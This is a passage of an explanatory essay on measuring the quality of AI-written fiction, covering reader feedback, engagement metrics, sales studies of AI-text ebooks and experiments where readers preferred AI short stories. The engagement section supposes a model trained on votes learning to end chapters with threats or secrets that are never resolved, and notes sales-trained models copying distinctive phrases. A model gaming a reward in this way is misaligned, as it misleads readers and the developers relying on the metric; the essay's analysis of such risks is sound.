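The open-source platform *AutoFiction* (2026) applies some of these ideas to complete books. It hosts 41 AI-generated books in various genres and collects reviews, comments on chapters, notes on individual paragraphs, and measures of engagement such as reading time. In early feedback, readers praised some descriptions and concepts but also reported frequent problems with long-range coherence and prose, including repeated ideas, distracting details and weak dialogue.

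The feedback includes both local faults, such as weak dialogue, and global ones, such as repeated ideas, but it can't show how much each kind affects a reader's overall opinion. It may also represent the later chapters poorly if few readers reached them.

Combining several kinds of feedback makes each easier to interpret. A reader who spends a long time on one chapter may be absorbed, confused or away from the book. If several readers slow down at the same point and note that they can't tell who is speaking, the developer knows where the problem is and what it is.

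### Reading time, votes and sales

Engagement is an attractive signal because readers supply it without being paid. Serial fiction, which authors publish chapter by chapter, can provide it within hours of a chapter's release. A developer could measure how many people vote for the chapter, comment on it or go on to the next one.

Fong and colleagues studied votes and comments on an online reading platform. For each chapter, they used a language model to generate 50 possible versions of the next one, then averaged features of those versions to estimate what readers expected. Voting and commenting rates were associated with how positive and how intense the expected emotion was, and with how quickly and how indirectly the story was expected to move. These associations held after the researchers accounted for features of the text readers had already seen. The researchers caution that the associations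 don't prove that expectations cause engagement.

If expectations do matter, engagement partly rewards a chapter for what readers expect from later ones. A policy trained on engagement could learn to end every chapter with a threat or a secret, whether or not the book ever resolves them. By the time readers discover that it doesn't, dozens of chapters will already have scored well. The share of readers who continue to the next chapter also can't measure the book's ending, because no chapter follows it. Whether they start another book by the same author would be a better sign.

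The people still voting late in a serial are also the ones who liked it most. If 1,000 people start a story and 90% continue after each chapter, only about 47 reach chapter 30. The share of these remaining readers who vote may rise even if the writing gets worse. The share of chapter 29's readers who go on to chapter 30 is less misleading, but it still ignores everyone who left earlier.

A low number of ratings is also ambiguous. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that many of the self-published books in the recent influx have few ratings on Amazon, which may mean that people aren't reading them, don't like them, or both.

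Sales are a clearer measure, but people buy a book before they read it. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published ebooks. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the sample but only 12.1% of early sales. Books with no AI text made up 62.9% of the sample and 71.7% of early sales, so on average they sold nearly twice as many copies as books with more than 25%. But the share of sales going to books with more than 25% AI text grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026, and one such book sold 80,431 copies.

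Cover, price and marketing all affect these sales figures. The books also carried no disclosure of AI use, and their publishers may have edited the text heavily, so the figures are weak evidence of what a model can write alone.

Training on sales could also encourage copying. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that, among the best-selling books, those with substantial AI text used more distinctive phrases from existing books than those with none. They counted a phrase as distinctive only if it appeared in at most five volumes in Google Books and nowhere in a very large sample of the internet. Among the books with substantial AI text, those with higher revenue tended to use more of these phrases.

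### Why liking AI short stories doesn't settle the matter

In August 2026, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published a study in which readers preferred AI fiction. According to Crónica's *Los lectores prefieren las historias creadas con IA* (2026), 1,682 people each read one short story and rated its quality and how engaging it was. ChatGPT generated three of the six stories, and the other three came from a well-regarded literary magazine or collection. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that the AI stories had an advantage of 6% for quality and 8% for engagement.

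The researchers also told readers, sometimes falsely, whether a person or an AI had written the story. Stories labeled as human scored higher whoever had written them, Digital Trends reports. The highest ratings went to AI stories that readers believed a person had written, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). The study's preprint, *Bot or not*, describes two further experiments in which 905 people read one human story and one AI story and did no better than chance at telling which was which. Accuracy was higher among people who claimed expertise in AI, but not among those who claimed expertise in literature.

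This is good evidence that ordinary readers can enjoy AI-written short fiction. It is much weaker evidence about novels, partly because there were only six stories. Each had about 280 readers, which mostly averages out differences between readers but not between stories. If short stories vary as much as the novels in the earlier calculation, the choice of three stories per group would typically shift the gap between the groups by about 0.7 points on a 7-point scale, whereas a 6% advantage over an average rating of 5 is only 0.3 points.

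The qualities that help a short story may also matter less over 12 hours of reading. According to Crónica, Weisberg suggests that AI writing tends to be clearer, more direct and easier to process, while the human stories were subtler and more complex. An easy style is welcome in a novel too, but it doesn't prevent contradictions 27 chapters apart, and directness can spoil a mystery that depends on withholding information.

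*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) also reports that readers preferred AI writing to the work of expert writers in blind comparisons of excerpts. The researchers acknowledged that a language model could not yet automatically balance coherence, theme and plot over thousands of words, though they expected that to change. They also argued that good excerpts are useful building blocks, since people write novels piece by piece and revise them. That supports using AI with a human editor, who can read the whole manuscript and notice problems that excerpts don't show.

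Repeating the first Villanova experiment with six novels would take about 20,000 hours of reading and cost about $400,000, and it would still compare only three books with three others.
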